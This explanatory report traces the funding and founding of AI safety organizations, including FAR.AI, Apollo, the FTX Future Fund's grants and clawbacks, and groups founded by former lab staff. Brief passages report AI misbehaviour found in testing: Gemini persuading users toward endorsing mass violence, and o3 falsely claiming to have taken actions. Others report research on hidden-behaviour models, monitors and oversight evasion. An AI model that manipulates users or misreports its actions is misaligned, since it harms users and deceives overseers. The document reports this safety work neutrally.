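Open Philanthropy was supporting FAR.AI by July 2023, and may have started earlier. In April 2024 it awarded FAR.AI $2,160,000 over three years for general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*, which copies the donor's entry.

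Open Philanthropy has revised some of its published grant amounts. It announced $2,400,000 for research projects that Ethan Perez would mentor. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* lists what is almost certainly the same grant at $680,000, an amount that Open Philanthropy updated in September 2025. The page gives no reason for the reduction. Adding up the amounts first announced could overstate what FAR.AI received.

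### How FAR.AI grew

FAR.AI planned to try many lines of research and expand the most promising, whereas Apollo committed to one problem. For this reason, FAR.AI called itself a research "incubator and accelerator". One of its early projects found weaknesses in AI systems that play the board game Go better than any human. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) reports that by December of that year FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 academic papers. It had also opened FAR.Labs, a shared office in Berkeley with 40 active members, and had organized events for more than 160 machine learning researchers.

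FAR.AI soon began receiving grants for other projects, as Rethink Priorities had done for Apollo. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $580,000 through FAR AI, Inc. to the Safe AI Forum, which runs international dialogues on AI safety. Another grant from that year names the forum's own institute as the recipient, so the forum seems to have separated from FAR.AI around then. Gleave is on the forum's board.

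FAR.AI also funds academics and independent researchers. According to the *Grantmaking* page on its website, the money comes from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant. Open Philanthropy is therefore the original source of these awards, even if FAR.AI is the only named donor. FAR.AI considered only people nominated by established experts because it did not have enough staff to assess open applications.

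#### The $30 million raised in 2025

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown, and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI did not publish how much each had promised, but other records help narrow down the amounts.

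The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $919,000 for FAR.AI in its 2025 round, about 3% of the total. The AI Safety Fund's contribution was probably small too, because FAR.AI was one of 11 recipients, including Apollo, that shared a little over $5 million, an average of roughly half a million dollars each. If the two funds gave nothing else, more than $24 million must have come from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, CSET and any supporters that FAR.AI did not name.

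Coefficient probably supplied the largest part of this, since it is the biggest donor in the field and comes first in FAR.AI's list, though neither fact proves it. FAR.AI's page does not date the $12 million for grantmaking, which may have arrived before 2025, so that figure doesn't settle the question.

The list of five funders is also less varied than it looks. Open Philanthropy paid for the launch of Georgetown's CSET, so some of the money from Georgetown may have come from Open Philanthropy too. Schmidt Sciences is more clearly a separate source. It also made Gleave a fellow of its programme for early-career researchers, as *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* announces. His project is to create models with hidden behaviours and then develop tools to find and remove those behaviours.

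FAR.AI planned to use the new money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team and train at least 20 fellows annually. It also began working more directly for regulators. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) records $500,000 for a FAR.AI team that is developing tests of whether models manipulate people. The European Union's AI Office needs such tests to enforce its rules.

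In an earlier test, FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused to endorse such violence when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed the result, Google built its own tests and cut the rate at which Gemini complied by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge. A commercial evaluator might lose a customer over such a result. However, Founders Pledge is explaining why it chose to fund FAR.AI, so it has a reason to present the work well.

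### How far each moved from its first backers

Tallinn's early funding is the easiest to compare. The table lists grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and related 2023 grants through Lightspeed Grants, a programme whose largest donor was Tallinn. It also includes Moskovitz's share of the 2026 grants.

| Funding round | Apollo | FAR.AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2022 | Not yet founded | $524,000 |
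| First half of 2023 | None listed | $3,091,000 |
| Second half of 2023 | $882,500 | $876,577 |
| 2024 | $251,000 | $383,000 |
| 2025 | None listed | $919,000 |
| 2026 | $315,000 | $875,000 |
| Total | $1,448,500 | $6,668,577 |

FAR.AI has received more than four times as much as Apollo from this source. The difference is similar for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose two grants to Apollo total $3,714,180. Its grants to FAR.AI with a known amount total $14,840,000, including money for FAR.AI to pass on. FAR.AI has added new donors while keeping the old ones, so it has moved only modestly away from its first backers and may not have reduced Coefficient's share of its funding at all.

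Apollo has moved further, because its investors now own part of it. A donor who dislikes a charity's decisions can refuse the next grant, but shareholders usually have a say in who sits on a company's board. Apollo did not name Tallinn or Coefficient among its investors. Hobbhahn is still chief executive and Akin chief operating officer, but Alexander Meinke now heads research.

Apollo's earlier donors have also kept giving. In 2026 Moskovitz gave the new company $306,000 and Tallinn gave it $9,000, both for its work on scheming and governance. These gifts pay for work that might not interest customers, while investors pay for the product. It is unclear how much Apollo still depends on philanthropy, because it has not published the size of its seed round or its income from sales.

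## FTX Future Fund grants and what became of them

Apollo Research opened some months after the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, which might have become AI safety's largest donor. The fund launched at the end of February 2022, and its team resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In between, it promised money to Redwood, ARC and many others. Some never received the money, and others had to decide whether to return it.

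### How the fund worked

The fund was part of the FTX Foundation. Blockworks reported in *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* that most of the foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. When the fund launched, it said it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle manage $1 billion. Open Philanthropy gave about $650 million to all its causes in 2022, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, a review from late 2023.

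Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill signed the resignation letter, which a journalist posted on Twitter (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead had investigated Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants to Redwood, and MacAskill, a philosopher, was one of the founders of effective altruism, so the Future Fund had close ties to earlier donors from the start.

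The fund tested several ways of giving money away, including a regranting scheme that gave people outside the fund their own budgets for grants. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, which announced the scheme, describes a first group of 21 regrantors, with budgets that typically ran from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By April there were more than 100, some with as little as $100,000. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the fund's staff checked it for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund also paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how well they chose.

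The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported in June that its regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, although more than half of the regrantors had not yet made any. An open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69, or 4%. Staff found another 25 projects themselves, and these received $73 million of the $132 million total.

AI received about $20 million of that total, in 76 grants. This was less than the fund gave to work on biological risks and other catastrophes ($30 million) or to effective altruism itself ($34 million). The final total for AI safety is less certain but was probably a little over $30 million. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* puts the money earmarked for AI safety at $30 million and also lists $500 million for Anthropic. That $500 million bought FTX a stake in the company, so adding the two figures would greatly exaggerate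 the fund's support for nonprofits.

The open call, which used a simple application form, was partly an attempt to find founders outside the usual networks. The fund hoped to hear from technology entrepreneurs who had perhaps read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, but had never worked on the subject. It rated the result "worse than expected" because most of the applications that interested it came from effective altruists or people already in the field.

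### What happened to the grants

The table lists the largest known FTX awards for AI safety and some smaller ones. Ought, AI Impacts and Cornell University existed before 2022.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research | $6.6 million | Not published | Promised, reportedly never paid |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | Not published | Paid; FTX's new managers sought records |
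| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, an AI research assistant | Awarded; payment unconfirmed |
| Cornell University | $1.5 million | Lionel Levine's work on alignment theory | Awarded; payment unconfirmed |
| ARC | $1.25 million | Not published | Paid, then returned less costs |
| ML Safety Scholars | Up to $490,000 | Nine-week summer course for up to 100 students | Awarded; payment unconfirmed |
| AI Impacts | Up to $250,000 | Repeat of its survey of AI researchers | Awarded; payment unconfirmed |
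| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Competition prizes | Awarded; payment unconfirmed |

The amounts may overlap. The Center for AI Safety ran the trojan competition, so its $6.5 million may include the prize money.

Redwood's $6.6 million award probably came after mid-June, because the fund's AI grants up to then leave little room for one that large. Redwood lost money it had been expecting but did not have to repay anything. It had also received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy that August.

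Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably fail to honour "many committed grants", but they did not list the grants. Nearly half of the fund's grants up to June were for less than $50,000, and many of these supported students or people changing careers.

### Why a charity may have to repay a gift

When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining property forms an estate, which its new managers use to pay creditors. US law also lets them demand the return of some money the company paid out before it failed, which is called a clawback. They can argue that the company made a payment to defraud its creditors, or that it was already insolvent and got too little in return.

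Even an innocent recipient can generally keep the company's money only to the extent that it gave something of value in return. A supplier can argue that it delivered goods worth what the company paid, but a charity usually can't make that argument because a donor gets little or nothing back that creditors could sell.

The claim is for a sum of money, so it remains even after the charity has spent the gift. The charity then has to find the same amount in its reserves or from new donors, who may not want to pay FTX's creditors.

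GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX's money through another charity, the New Ventures Fund, and in May 2022 passed all of it on to the charities it recommends. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024. The settlement protected the charities that had received the money.

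ARC was in an easier position because it had spent little of its grant and had other donors. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set aside $1.25 million and by 2024 had returned it to the FTX estate, minus legal and administrative expenses. ARC thought the moral question was harder for organizations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX.

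### The Center for AI Safety and the estate

FTX paid the Center for AI Safety between May and September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate asked the center for information about the payments. The estate says the center refused.

On 25 October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena to the Center for AI Safety. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that the estate wanted details of FTX's payments to the center and any contracts between them. The estate was investigating where FTX's money had gone and had not yet sued the center for repayment. Repaying the full $6.5 million would have been very expensive for the center, because the sum was nearly as much as all the contributions in its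 2022 tax filing.

No later suit or settlement seems to be public. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* reports that the estate had two years from the bankruptcy to sue grantees and apparently did not ask for more time. That deadline passed in November 2024. A letter demanding repayment would not have extended the deadline, but a signed agreement to allow more time would have. The center may therefore have settled privately, signed such an agreement, or kept the money because the estate never sued.

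The deadline was less reassuring for grantees outside the United States, because other countries' laws might give the estate longer. One recipient in New Zealand wrote that he would not be completely sure until a six-year limit there had passed, though he doubted that FTX's lawyers would pursue a small grant abroad. Another recipient gave away the full amount of a small grant after the American deadline passed.

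### The Effective Ventures settlement

The American arm of Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, received about $22.5 million from FTX in 2022 and another $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019. It agreed to return all of the 2022 money, and FTX's bankruptcy estate effectively gave up the older payments, which were probably harder to recover.

Its British counterpart returned $4,246,503. The charity decided to settle after taking independent legal advice, and the Charity Commission, the British regulator, took no part in the negotiations, according to the commission's account, reproduced in Habryka's *Quick takes*. Together the two charities returned about $26.8 million, almost as much as FTX's grants for AI safety.

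Most of the money Effective Ventures returned had not gone to AI safety organizations. About $750,000 of it had been for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and Effective Ventures confirmed it would not use ordinary donations to that fund to pay the estate.

The estate may have had less reason to pursue small grantees over time. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that higher cryptocurrency prices and the value of FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic had reduced the need for clawbacks. The report was about lawsuits against former insiders and business partners, so this reasoning may not explain how the estate treated charities. If it does, FTX's investment in Anthropic helped AI safety nonprofits keep their grants.

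### Who replaced FTX

Open Philanthropy funded three of the eight core organizations in late 2022. It gave the Center for AI Safety $5.16 million and ARC $1.25 million in November, then FAR.AI $625,000 in December.

ARC is the clearest case of another funder replacing an FTX grant. Open Philanthropy gave it $1,250,000, exactly the amount of the FTX grant, and ARC had said that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy had already given ARC $265,000, so ARC did not have to find a new donor.

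The Center for AI Safety's grant may have been a replacement too, though a donor often needs more than a few weeks to assess an application of that size. Timing alone is weak evidence of replacement, because Open Philanthropy was funding young organizations anyway. Its *FAR AI* (2022) records general support in the month after the collapse for FAR.AI, which had no known FTX grant to replace.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also increased its giving, from roughly $18 million in 2022 to $21 million in the first half of 2023 alone, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. FAR.AI received more than $3 million of that. SFF recommended about $909,000 for the Center for AI Safety in its second round of 2023.

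#### Whether money became more concentrated

After FTX collapsed, the field depended more on Open Philanthropy and SFF than it had in mid-2022, when FTX was a third large donor. It is less clear whether the field depended on them more than it had in 2021, since they were the main donors before FTX arrived and FTX made grants for less than nine months.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that in 2024 Open Philanthropy gave AI safety $63.6 million, SFF $13.2 million and the LTFF $4 million. Open Philanthropy and SFF therefore gave 95% of the three funders' total. Their combined share was about the same in 2023, but Open Philanthropy's share of the total rose from 57% to 79% because SFF gave much less in 2024. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2024, $168 million, includes security and training and would raise its share to about 91%.

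The LTFF also relied partly on Open Philanthropy. It paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, many of them small grants of the kind FTX had also made (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Open Philanthropy supplied between two-fifths and half of the fund's money in 2022, then switched to matching other people's donations up to a limit. By September 2023 the fund was short by about $450,000 a month.

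Five new grantmakers appeared in 2023, and four of them together committed between $8.5 million and $9.7 million that year. Some of this money came from existing donors. Jaan Tallinn was the main funder of one of the five, Lightspeed Grants, which received about 600 applications for roughly $5 million. Another, Manifund, used the regranting model that FTX had tested.

#### What closed or never opened

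In July 2023, the researcher John Wentworth said that alignment grantmakers were short of money rather than good projects. He had mostly heard the opposite from them for several years, and he thought the change had come within the previous month or two. FTX's collapse probably contributed, but the timing suggests it was not the only cause. The field had more researchers by then, and donors had a clearer idea of what to fund, including evaluations of AI models.

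No AI safety organization is known to have closed because of the collapse. Organizations that never started because of it are harder to count, since they left no tax filings. In June 2022 the fund was recruiting for a start-up of its own and planned to look for founders for other projects it wanted to see, but those plans ended with the fund.

### Whether organizations left effective altruism

Funding in the year after FTX's collapse suggests that AI safety organizations stayed close to effective altruism, contrary to the common claim that the collapse drove them away. Open Philanthropy became the Center for AI Safety's main donor, and Apollo began in 2023 almost entirely on money from Open Philanthropy and SFF. FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF all belonged to the same movement, so replacing FTX with one of the others did not change an organization's network.

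Some people distanced themselves from the label. Hendrycks did so in July 2023, but he said he had never been an adherent, so his statement is not evidence that he left because of FTX.

Several organizations later found donors outside the movement, as METR did through the Audacious Project. The collapse may have encouraged them to look, but AI had also become far more prominent. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month FTX failed, so the dates don't show which mattered more. Longview Philanthropy noticed growing interest in AI safety in 2023 and expected it to bring in more donations.

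Not all of the new donors were new to the field. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a later EA Forum post, mentions Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund among the funders starting to make larger grants. McCaleb had already given through SFF in 2021, before the FTX Future Fund existed.

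## Organizations founded by former AI company employees

People who leave a frontier lab to start a nonprofit may have relied little on effective altruism, since they could have learned about AI's risks and met their colleagues and donors at work. ARC and METR both had founders from OpenAI. Later examples are the AI Futures Project, Palisade Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The best way to tell whether these organizations came out of industry is to look at what their founders did before they joined a lab.

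### Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo left a philosophy doctorate to work at AI Impacts, then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk and then to OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project's blog. Both of his earlier employers had close ties to the movement. MIRI received the 2023 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for AI Impacts, and the Center on Long-Term Risk grew out of the Effective Altruism Foundation.

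Kokotajlo was a governance researcher at OpenAI, where he worked on scenario planning. He writes that he quit because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He was already known as a forecaster when he joined in 2022. In 2021, he had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. Sizzltek Wiki's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who wrote in 2025 that a number of its predictions had "proved prescient".

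The AI Futures Project began in October 2024 as Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc, according to Krisyotam Wiki's *AI Futures Project*. It is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI agents become better than people at everything around the end of 2027.

The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, whom it does not name. It is unclear which gave first. In 2025 the fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn give the project $2,035,000, including a $500,000 matching pledge that he would pay only if other people also donated.

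Kokotajlo is the only one of the seven staff members whose biography mentions a job at a frontier lab. Thomas Larsen, who leads research with Eli Lifland, previously worked at MIRI. Lauren Mangla, the managing director, came from Constellation, and Nicole Sanna, the chief of staff, worked at EA Funds. Some of the seven may have joined after the founding year.

### Jeffrey Ladish and Palisade Research

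Jeffrey Ladish helped build Anthropic's information security programme, according to Palisade Research, but he may never have been an employee of the company. Ladish writes on his website that he did the work through his consulting company, Gordian. He also helped dozens of technology companies, philanthropic organizations and "existential-risk-focused projects" set up secure systems. It is unclear how much of his work for other clients came before Anthropic, or why he stopped working for the company, though he may have finished the job he was hired to do.

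Palisade studies how well AI systems can hack and whether people can keep control of them. *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024) is an interview whose topics include removing a model's safety training and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Ladish's work at Anthropic was close to protecting weights. Removing safety training takes no inside knowledge of a lab, because anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public.

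Palisade's earliest recorded grants are from the second half of 2023, when Tallinn gave it $401,627 through Lightspeed Grants and $164,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF lists Palisade itself as the receiving charity, so Palisade seems not to have needed a fiscal sponsor by then.

Most of Tallinn's later support depended on Palisade finding other donors. Of the $1,133,000 that SFF recommended for Palisade in 2025, $928,000 was a matching pledge. In its appeal, *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*, Palisade offered to match gifts one for one up to $1.1 million. If it reached the target, Palisade expected to keep operating through 2026 and hire four to seven people.

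### Miles Brundage and AVERI

Miles Brundage worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's research agency, before joining OpenAI, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*. He spent seven years at the company, where he led its policy research and a team that prepared for AGI, and left in October 2024.

*Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) describes Brundage's departure from OpenAI as a decision to build an independent nonprofit. He gave a fuller reason in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), saying he had learned at OpenAI that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules".

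Brundage co-founded AVERI in 2025 and announced it in January 2026. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* credits "OpenAI alumni" in the plural, so he may not be the only founder from OpenAI. AVERI wants outside auditors to check the labs' safety claims, but it doesn't plan to become an auditing firm. It researches what the standards should be, builds tools for auditors and works with companies on trial audits.

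By its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, names these donors:

- Halcyon Futures, which makes grants and investments in AI security
- Fathom
- Coefficient Giving
- Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator
- Craig Falls
- Good Forever Foundation
- AI Underwriting Company, an insurer
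- Sympatico Ventures
- several current and former employees of frontier labs, none of them executives

No donor gave a majority of the funding, so Coefficient Giving, the donor with the best-documented ties to effective altruism, gave at most $3.75 million. It provided a much larger share of the early funding for Epoch and Apollo.

AVERI's board consists of Brundage, Max Henderson and Mike McCormick, the chief executive of Halcyon Futures, which has funded AVERI. Karnofsky, also a donor's chief executive, similarly helped to govern Redwood. McCormick was a partner at a venture capital firm with more than $1 billion under management, and since 2022 he has funded and incubated AI security projects, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. It is unclear whether Halcyon incubated AVERI or only funded it.

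### The resignations of 2026

Several researchers left frontier labs in protest in 2026, but the two most prominent are not known to have founded any organizations. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'*). *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed.

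Coxon thinks no company can responsibly build an AI that surpasses people unless governments intervene or the companies slow down together. A new research nonprofit would do little about that directly, which may be one reason he has not started one. He had also left only a month before. Kokotajlo took about six months to found his organization, so these resignations may still lead to new organizations.

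Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in July over the company's agreements with the Pentagon. He objected that Google had licensed its technology without binding restrictions against autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

The clearest example of a new organization from that year is Sampura Research, a nonprofit started by former Google researchers. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that Rishub Jain and his co-founder had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged. They plan to build a "judge" that combines an AI system with human reviewers to help companies stop their models from going rogue. The AI system might, for example, pass uncertain cases to a person. Sampura will publish a ranking that compares this judge with all-human and all-AI reviewers.

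Jain argues on technical grounds that a model is less likely to learn to evade its overseers if people take part from the beginning. It is unclear who funded Sampura, or whether its founders had any tie to effective altruism before they worked at Google.

### What a lab job gives a founder

Brundage credits his practical experience at OpenAI, which probably matters more for AVERI's work than lab experience does for forecasting or testing public models. Someone designing an audit needs to know which records a company keeps and who makes its decisions.

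Former employees also have contacts, both inside and outside industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AVERI's launch paper, has 48 authors, including staff of GovAI, METR, Apollo and Epoch AI. None of them lists a frontier lab as an employer.

It is harder to attribute an organization's access to AI models to its founder's previous job. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered AVERI free use of their models, but Apollo has tested unreleased models even though Hobbhahn did not come from an AI lab.

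Lab employees often receive part of their pay in shares, which could support a founder for years without a grant, though none of these founders is known to have used shares this way. So far the shares matter more as a source of donations from other people. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates that $40 billion a year in philanthropic money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings.

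#### Confidentiality and shares

Companies can also use shares to keep former staff quiet. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, its exit agreement barred signers from criticizing the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. He refused and expected to lose his. After the press reported on the agreement that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's earned shares and released most former staff from the ban on criticism. The AI Futures Project's page about its staff and funding doesn't mention whether he still has any OpenAI shares.

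Ordinary confidentiality is a separate duty that usually continues after an employee leaves. Former employees may criticize a lab's conduct but not publish its technical secrets. Their forecasts are therefore hard to assess, because readers can't tell whether a prediction is based on public evidence or on something the forecaster saw at work and cannot cite.

Brundage and colleagues want stricter rules for people who audit AI companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and there would be a waiting period for anyone moving between a lab and an auditor. AVERI is a think tank, so these rules would not strictly apply to it. But Brundage does not say in his launch post whether he holds shares in OpenAI, which readers would need to know to judge AVERI by the standard it proposes for others.

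#### Money from companies and their staff

AVERI has the clearest funding policy of the four. It accepts free use of models but no cash from the companies that develop them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), but it accepts donations from non-executive lab employees, which METR now refuses. Brundage defended these donors to Kahn as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, but those who still hold shares would lose money if an audit damaged their company.

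The AI Underwriting Company, a donor to AVERI from outside the labs, would benefit commercially if AVERI succeeded. The company writes safety standards, and Brundage told Kahn that it values audits as a way to check whether its customers comply with them. Rajiv Dattani, formerly METR's chief operating officer, now works at the company and co-wrote AVERI's launch paper.

An earlier version of the AI Futures Project's website said that all its money came from charitable donations and grants. This excludes contracts with AI companies, but not gifts from them or their staff. Palisade does not appear to have published a policy on taking money from AI companies or holding shares in them. There is no sign that Anthropic, a former client of Palisade's founder, Ladish, has paid Palisade, though Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has drawn attention to its research.

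### Whether industry is a separate origin

None of the four organizations can be shown to have come from industry alone. The evidence against an origin separate from effective altruism is strongest for the AI Futures Project. Its founder had worked in the movement's network before joining OpenAI, and SFF is one of its two main funders. The project meets the broad definition of a link to effective altruism, and it also meets the middle definition if SFF supplied at least half of its first-year funding.

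Palisade probably meets the broad definition through Tallinn's early grants. The middle definition also requires an earlier job in the movement, which Ladish's consulting for unnamed clients doesn't establish.

AVERI has a confirmed tie to the movement only if university centres such as FHI count, and even then it meets only the broad definition. Brundage decided to focus on AI policy before he joined OpenAI. He describes AVERI as the culmination of the 14 years since that decision, half of which he spent at the company.

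The best argument for treating industry as an origin is that these founders acted because of their experience at the labs. Kokotajlo quit over what he expected OpenAI to do, and Brundage built an organization around a gap he had noticed there. Without those jobs, both men might still have worked on AI risk, but probably not in these organizations. A founder's time at a lab can therefore help explain an organization's form, even when the founder came from an older network.

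The sample may also leave out people with purely industrial backgrounds. Labs have hired from effective altruism and the rationalist community for years, and employees who already worried about AI are probably the most likely to leave for a nonprofit. Others can start a company instead. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count of 29 new research companies that raised $23 billion in two years, about 3,000 times what AVERI had raised at its launch. A researcher with no ties to AI safety donors who leaves a lab therefore has a financial reason to start a company rather than a nonprofit.

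## Nonprofits founded outside effective altruism and rationalism

Several founders from the frontier labs already had ties to effective altruism. Founders without such ties are easier to find among professors, researchers on technology and society, and industry engineers. Five organizations are commonly considered outside both effective altruism and the rationalist community. LawZero and Transluce are research labs with academic founders. Humane Intelligence runs public tests of AI models, the AI Now Institute studies the power of technology companies, and MLCommons is an industry consortium that writes benchmarks.

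### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award in computer science, launched LawZero on 3 June 2025. Mila, a Montreal research institute that Bengio also founded, incubated LawZero and remains its operating partner. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) traces the project to 2023, when Bengio changed the direction of his research because private labs were advancing quickly towards AGI.

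LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts what is true but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. One proposed use is to check actions that other AI systems propose. The Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action causes harm and block it if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. Wikipedia's *LawZero* summarizes the design in three parts. Developers would rewrite the training data to separate factual claims from opinions. They would never train the system on the effects its answers have in the world, so training would give it no incentive to influence events. One component would propose explanations, and a neutral one would estimate how likely they are.

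LawZero had raised about $30 million by its launch, which Bengio expected to cover its basic research for around 18 months. It named five donors without giving amounts: the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The AI news site The Decoder describes many of these donors as part of the effective altruism movement.

The list supports that description fairly well. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn are the field's two largest early donors, and Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages other people's money, and LawZero credits one gift to Tallinn and the "Survival and Flourishing DAF", an account at that foundation. This connects Tallinn to three of the five names. Only Schmidt Sciences is clearly a separate source outside the movement.

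Open Philanthropy had also supported Bengio long before LawZero existed. Its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) records $2.4 million over four years, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators. Open Philanthropy later gave Mila another $2 million over two years for safety research. These grants paid for research at a university where Bengio already had a post, so they don't count as earlier work for the movement.

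The first board points away from effective altruism. LawZero (2026) announced it in January, seven months after the launch:

- Maria Eitel, the chair, founded the Nike Foundation.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice.
- Yuval Noah Harari is a historian and bestselling author.
- Valérie Pisano is chief executive of Mila.
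- John Rose is a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce.
- Bengio is co-president and scientific director.

None of them is known to have worked for an effective altruist organization. According to an interview with Bengio on the EA Forum, LawZero has advertised jobs through 80,000 Hours, but that does not count as a tie to effective altruism.

LawZero does not meet the middle and narrow definitions of a link to effective altruism, because the movement neither employed Bengio nor incubated his organization. It meets the broad definition if Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and similar donors gave at least half of the first year's money, which seems likely but is unproven. The result is similar for the Berkeley centre founded by Russell, who was also an established professor and relied on the movement's donors.

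In August 2025, LawZero announced a grant from the Gates Foundation that brought its total funding to over $35 million. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that LawZero did not disclose the amount, but the difference between this total and the earlier one suggests about $5 million at most.

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero, several times what it had raised from donors. The final sum may be lower, since LawZero wrote "up to" in its own release, although BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* treats the full amount as secured. By Bengio's estimate, LawZero's launch money would have run out about three months after the announcement. LawZero needs large sums because it plans to spend most of its money on computing power.

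The new government funding is in tension with LawZero's reason for being a nonprofit, which was to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". Ministers in both countries presented the funding as a way to strengthen their countries' technological sovereignty. There is no sign that either government has interfered with the research, but LawZero will find it harder to refuse them than any one of its first donors.

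### Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024. Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, earned his doctorate at Stanford under the computer scientist Percy Liang. Schwettmann has a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences from MIT, where she studied how artificial and biological neural networks represent information, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*.

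Transluce's founders argued in their founding letter that AI companies cannot be the main judges of their own models' safety because they have a commercial interest in the outcome. They planned to build tools in public, test them on models that anyone can download, and bring them to labs and governments after outsiders had checked the tools.

People cannot read millions of records of a model's behaviour, so Transluce trains AI agents to search the records and explain what they find. In one method, an "investigator" model learns by trial and error to write realistic requests that draw out rare behaviour. Transluce used it to find that some downloadable models would recommend self-harm to users. Transluce also tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that the model often falsely claimed to have taken actions for the user. Transluce reports that more than 25 organizations, including Anthropic,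 METR, Redwood and Apollo, have used its software for analysing AI agents.

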